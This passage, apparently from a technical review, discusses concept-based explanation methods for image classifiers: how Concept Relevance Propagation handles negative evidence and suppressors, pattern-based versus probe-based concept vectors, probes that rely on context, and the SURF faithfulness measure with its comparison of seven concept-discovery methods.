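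The signs remain because the layers above these channels use the epsilon rule. Below the channels, z-plus keeps the sign it receives, so a blue area in the map for channel 94 marks something that activated the channel. Z-plus omits anything that inhibited the channel, as in the earlier example of a dog neuron.

Achtibat and colleagues also tested negative scores more directly than Nam and colleagues, who found that removing blue pixels lowered accuracy. They ranked the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 by relevance and switched them off one by one, starting with the most negative. Averaged over 250 images, the output stayed above 15% of its original value until only the last four channels remained. They report that switching off channels with negative relevance usually raises the network's confidence, as expected if those channels are evidence against the class. Zero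 is also a more natural replacement for a channel than for a pixel, because a zero after a ReLU means that the channel's feature was not detected, whereas a black pixel may look like part of an object.

Users can still miss this evidence because CRP, by default, ranks the channels from highest to lowest relevance and shows the first few. In the user study, people saw only the top four. Channels that count strongly against the class are at the bottom of the ranking, so a user has to ask for them. Herdt and Otero Baguer's method for single classes removes such evidence because it sets negative attributions to zero before it looks for concepts.

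### Concepts that are missing from the image

CRP does not solve the problem of encoded absence. In the Irish setter example, the inactive snout channel still has zero relevance. Its map is blank, and it ranks alongside hundreds of channels that have nothing to do with the decision.

The example images don't show what inhibits a neuron either. Relevance Maximization selects images in which a channel was highly relevant, so for the setter neuron it would show red coats. The snout would appear only among images that make the neuron less active, which is why Hesse and colleagues search for minimal activation. Reversing Relevance Maximization to find the lowest relevance would show images in which the setter neuron counted against the explained class, not what inhibits the neuron.

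CRP could, however, improve the other remedy Hesse and colleagues propose, which is to explain a class on images of other classes. If the image in the setter example also contained a snout, LRP-0 would give the coat channel +3 and the snout channel −2. CRP would then show that a named concept, "snout", counts against "Irish setter". This requires a signed rule at the layer where the inhibition occurs. When one convolutional channel inhibits another, the composite rule of Achtibat and colleagues applies z-plus, which assigns no relevance to the inhibiting channel.

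### Suppressors with names

The two-input linear model can be written with two hidden units that copy the inputs and an output that subtracts the second unit from the first. For the input (3, 2), LRP-0 assigns the units scores of 3 and −2, and CRP produces the pixel maps (3, 0) and (0, −2). These are the same scores that LRP gave before, but each now has its own map and possibly a name. The unit that contains only noise still has a large score.

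Relevance Maximization would also choose poor examples for the noise unit. The unit's relevance is minus its activation, so it is highest when the unit is inactive, and the chosen examples would be ones in which the unit detected nothing. In a classifier with many outputs, the user can often avoid this by choosing a class that the unit supports, but this isn't possible in a model with one output.

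The result improves if the network has already cancelled the distractor. Suppose a single hidden unit computes $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$. For the input (3, 2), its activation and relevance are both 1, which matches the target, but its pixel map is still (3, −2). A concept score can therefore be free of the distractor even when the heatmap for the same concept isn't. It is unclear how often this happens in real networks. Kindermans and colleagues found that weights were a poor guide to the signal even in the higher layers of VGG-16, which suggests that those layers still have distractors to cancel.

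Naming a feature does make it easier to test whether the network uses it or whether it merely stands out. In a network trained on skin images, CRP identified a channel for colourful plasters. Achtibat and colleagues copied the hidden activations of a plaster into 160 images without one, and the score for ordinary moles rose. When they replaced the plaster's activations with those of plain skin in 25 other images, that score fell. These interventions show that the network used the plaster, which no heatmap could have shown.

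Concept-level explanations still can't separate a shortcut from a suppressor, because changing either one changes the output. Telling which one plasters are requires knowing whether they are associated with moles in the data, and in this collection they are. Such an association is easy to count for a named concept but not for a single pixel, which rarely has the same meaning in two photographs.

### Filters and patterns for concepts

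Many concept methods use a linear classifier, known as a probe, rather than relying on individual channels. The probe is trained to separate the hidden activations of images with a concept, such as stripes, from those of images without it. Its weights serve as the concept's direction, called a concept activation vector. These weights are a filter in the sense used for the linear model, so they may point in a direction that helps cancel noise.

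Pahde and colleagues therefore proposed a pattern-based vector. As Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, describe it, the vector for a concept that is either present or absent is the difference between two averages:

$$v = \mu^+ - \mu^-,$$

where $\mu^+$ is the mean activation of images with the concept and $\mu^-$ the mean for images without it. This is the same remedy as before. The pattern for a target $t$ is $\mathrm{cov}[a,t]/\mathrm{var}[t]$. If $t$ is 1 for a share $\pi$ of the images and 0 for the rest, the covariance is $\pi(1-\pi)(\mu^+-\mu^-)$ and the variance is $\pi(1-\pi)$, which leaves the difference between the means.

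Suppose that a concept $t$ is −1 or 1 and that two hidden units contain $t+e$ and $e$, where $e$ is noise. The best probe has weights (1, −1), while the difference between the means is (2, 0). TCAV, a common method for measuring how a concept affects an output, takes the derivative of the output along the concept's direction, so the choice between these two directions matters. If the output copies the second unit, its gradient is (0, 1). The derivative is then −1 along the probe's direction, and researchers would wrongly conclude that the concept lowers the output. The derivative along the difference between the means is 0, which is correct because the second unit contains only noise.

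The pattern is less suitable than the probe for detecting the concept. Projecting the activations onto the pattern gives a multiple of $t+e$, which includes all the noise, while the probe recovers $t$ exactly. A user may therefore need the probe to detect the concept and the pattern to measure its effect.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues report that Pahde and colleagues found pattern-based vectors more robust to noise than probes. But in their own experiments on ResNet50, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found the two kinds of vector surprisingly similar, and the visualisations were usually indistinguishable. They trained on 100 images in a layer with far more than 100 dimensions, which may explain the similarity. When nearly all training images lie at about the same distance from the boundary, a linear classifier's weights come close to the difference between the class means.

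Pattern-based vectors also don't remove features that accompany the concept, because the linear remedy only removes noise that has no link to it. If photographs of cars usually contain roads, the average activation for cars includes the response to roads.

### Probes that miss their concept

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested how much probes depend on such accompanying features. For each of 148 kinds of object, including horses, cars and buildings, they trained an ordinary probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without it. They then trained a second probe to detect the object using only images without it. This probe was trained to separate images that the first probe had wrongly classified as containing the object from other images.

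On new images, the ordinary probes were right 81% of the time and the second probes 74%, compared with 50% for guessing. A probe's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that it has found its concept, since the context alone may be enough to predict the concept, as when fields and fences suggest a horse.

The two probes for each object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the ordinary probes for "sink" and "toilet". The 0.62 figure is harder to interpret because the first probe's mistakes defined the training set for the second. The two probes would be somewhat similar even if those mistakes had little to do with the objects' usual surroundings.

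Visualisations support the explanation that probes rely on context. The probe for "car" responded to roads and vegetation, and the one for "building" often relied on an upper corner of the picture, perhaps to detect sky. Probes that learned from object outlines, or that used the same weights at every position, were generally closer to the intended concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues still found some evidence that ordinary probes capture the concept, since moving activations along the "dog" direction raised the probability of dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with about 50% for most other classes.

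CRP doesn't train probes, but it has a similar weakness because people name its channels by looking at a few example images. If all the examples for a channel show horses in fields, a user may call it "horse" even if it responds to the fields. Masking the examples reduces this risk by showing only the relevant region. However, the masks come from the same backward pass as the maps, so they are no more precise.

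### How faithful are concept explanations?

A list of concepts may look sensible and still fail to account for the network's output. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, tested this by trying to reconstruct the output from the explanation. Their measure, called SURF, multiplies the strength of each concept in an image by its stated importance for a class and adds up the results:

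$$\hat{y}_c = \sum_k \alpha_{c,k}\, s_{c,k}(x).$$

Here $s_{c,k}(x)$ is the strength of concept $k$ for class $c$, and $\alpha_{c,k}$ is its importance. SURF compares the reconstructed outputs with the real ones for every class, both as logits and as probabilities.

They tested seven methods that discover concepts without labels on the final layer of a ResNet-50 trained on 101 kinds of object. Each method found five concepts per class. In the table, the probability error ranges from 0 (identical predictions) to 1 (no overlap), and the rank correlation compares the order of all the classes.

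| Method | Probability error | Same top class | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CDISCO, singular value decomposition | 0.932 | 0.2% | 0.002 |
| ConceptSHAP, concepts chosen to preserve accuracy | 0.882 | 6.3% | 0.005 |
| CRAFT, repeated matrix factorisation | 0.878 | 90.6% | 0.068 |
| ICE, matrix factorisation | 0.628 | 98.9% | 0.093 |
| MCD, subspaces | 0.426 | 99.4% | 0.145 |
| HU-MCD, subspaces found with image segmentation | 0.384 | 99.7% | 0.149 |
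| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% | 0.366 |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven methods is faithful. Five nearly always gave the right top class but ordered the remaining classes poorly. One reason is that most of the methods derive a class's concepts only from images of that class. Their concepts for "cat" may describe cats well but produce meaningless scores for a photograph of a dog. A test limited to the predicted class cannot detect this problem, and the occlusion tests for LRP have the same limitation.

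Matching the top class is a very weak check. When Kumar and Ahuja used the network's own final weights as the concepts but assigned them random importance, the reconstruction still gave the right class 97.5% of the time, although the rank correlation fell from 1.00 to 0.13. An older measure that ignored the importance scores still gave a perfect result.

SURF sets a demanding standard. Someone who wants to know why a network preferred one breed of dog to another may not care whether the explanation is accurate for 99 other classes. SURF also covers only the final layer, where a simple sum can reproduce the output exactly. The methods had only five concepts per class. Adding concepts helped MCD and HU-MCD up to a point, but several other methods improved little or became worse.

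Kumar and Ahuja did not test CRP. At the final linear layer, its complete list of scores would have no error, because the contributions $a_jw_{jc}$ add up to each logit apart from the bias. Any error would come from leaving concepts out, which users must do in practice. In VGG-16's last convolutional layer, Achtibat and colleagues found that it took 58 channels on average to cover 85% of the relevance supporting a prediction. An explanation with four or five channels omits much of that relevance.

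They argue that users can manage with fewer channels, because switching off the 14 most relevant ones lowered the network's output by 85%. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (2022) applies similar tests to networks that outline or locate objects, removing or inserting concepts for 100 randomly chosen predictions. Kumar and Ahuja distrust such tests because setting a concept to zero may not remove it cleanly, and a network may behave unpredictably when its hidden activations no longer resemble those of any real image. Zero is a normal value for one channel, but the network would not have met a photograph of a dog in training with all 14 of the main dog channels off.

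The channel test also covers only the predicted class, so it can't show whether the rankings are specific to that class. One could check this by applying the two-class patch test to channels, switching off the top channels for "laptop" and for "remote control" in turn.
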